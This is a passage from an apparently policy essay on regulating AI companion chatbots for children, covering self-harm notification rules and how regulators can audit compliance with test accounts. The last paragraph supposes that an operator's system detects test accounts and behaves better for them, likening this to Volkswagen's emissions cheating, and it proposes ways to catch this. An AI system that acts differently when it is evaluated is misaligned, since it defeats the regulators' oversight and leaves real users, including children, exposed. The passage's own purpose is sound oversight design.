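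Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. But the statute lets the operator connect the child directly to a crisis line instead, which matters for a child who is afraid of a parent. After serious self-harm, the operator must notify a parent if practicable, and this rule has no express exception for children in dangerous homes.

Regulators can check compliance with many other rules without reading users' conversations. They can open test accounts, claim to be fourteen, say goodbye and record the reply, much as De Freitas and colleagues did with scripted users. They can also ask a persona whether it is human or look through a gallery for childlike characters. Consumer agencies do the same kind of work when they look for illegal dolls on marketplaces, which doesn't require entering anyone's home.

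An operator might learn to recognise test accounts and treat them better than real users, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Regulators would therefore need a way to compare the tests with ordinary use. They could ask adult users to donate conversations, or require an operator to count certain kinds of reply and let an auditor check the counting software. Both methods would miss some violations that reading every log would reveal, but I think that is acceptable because most intimate conversations would stay unread.
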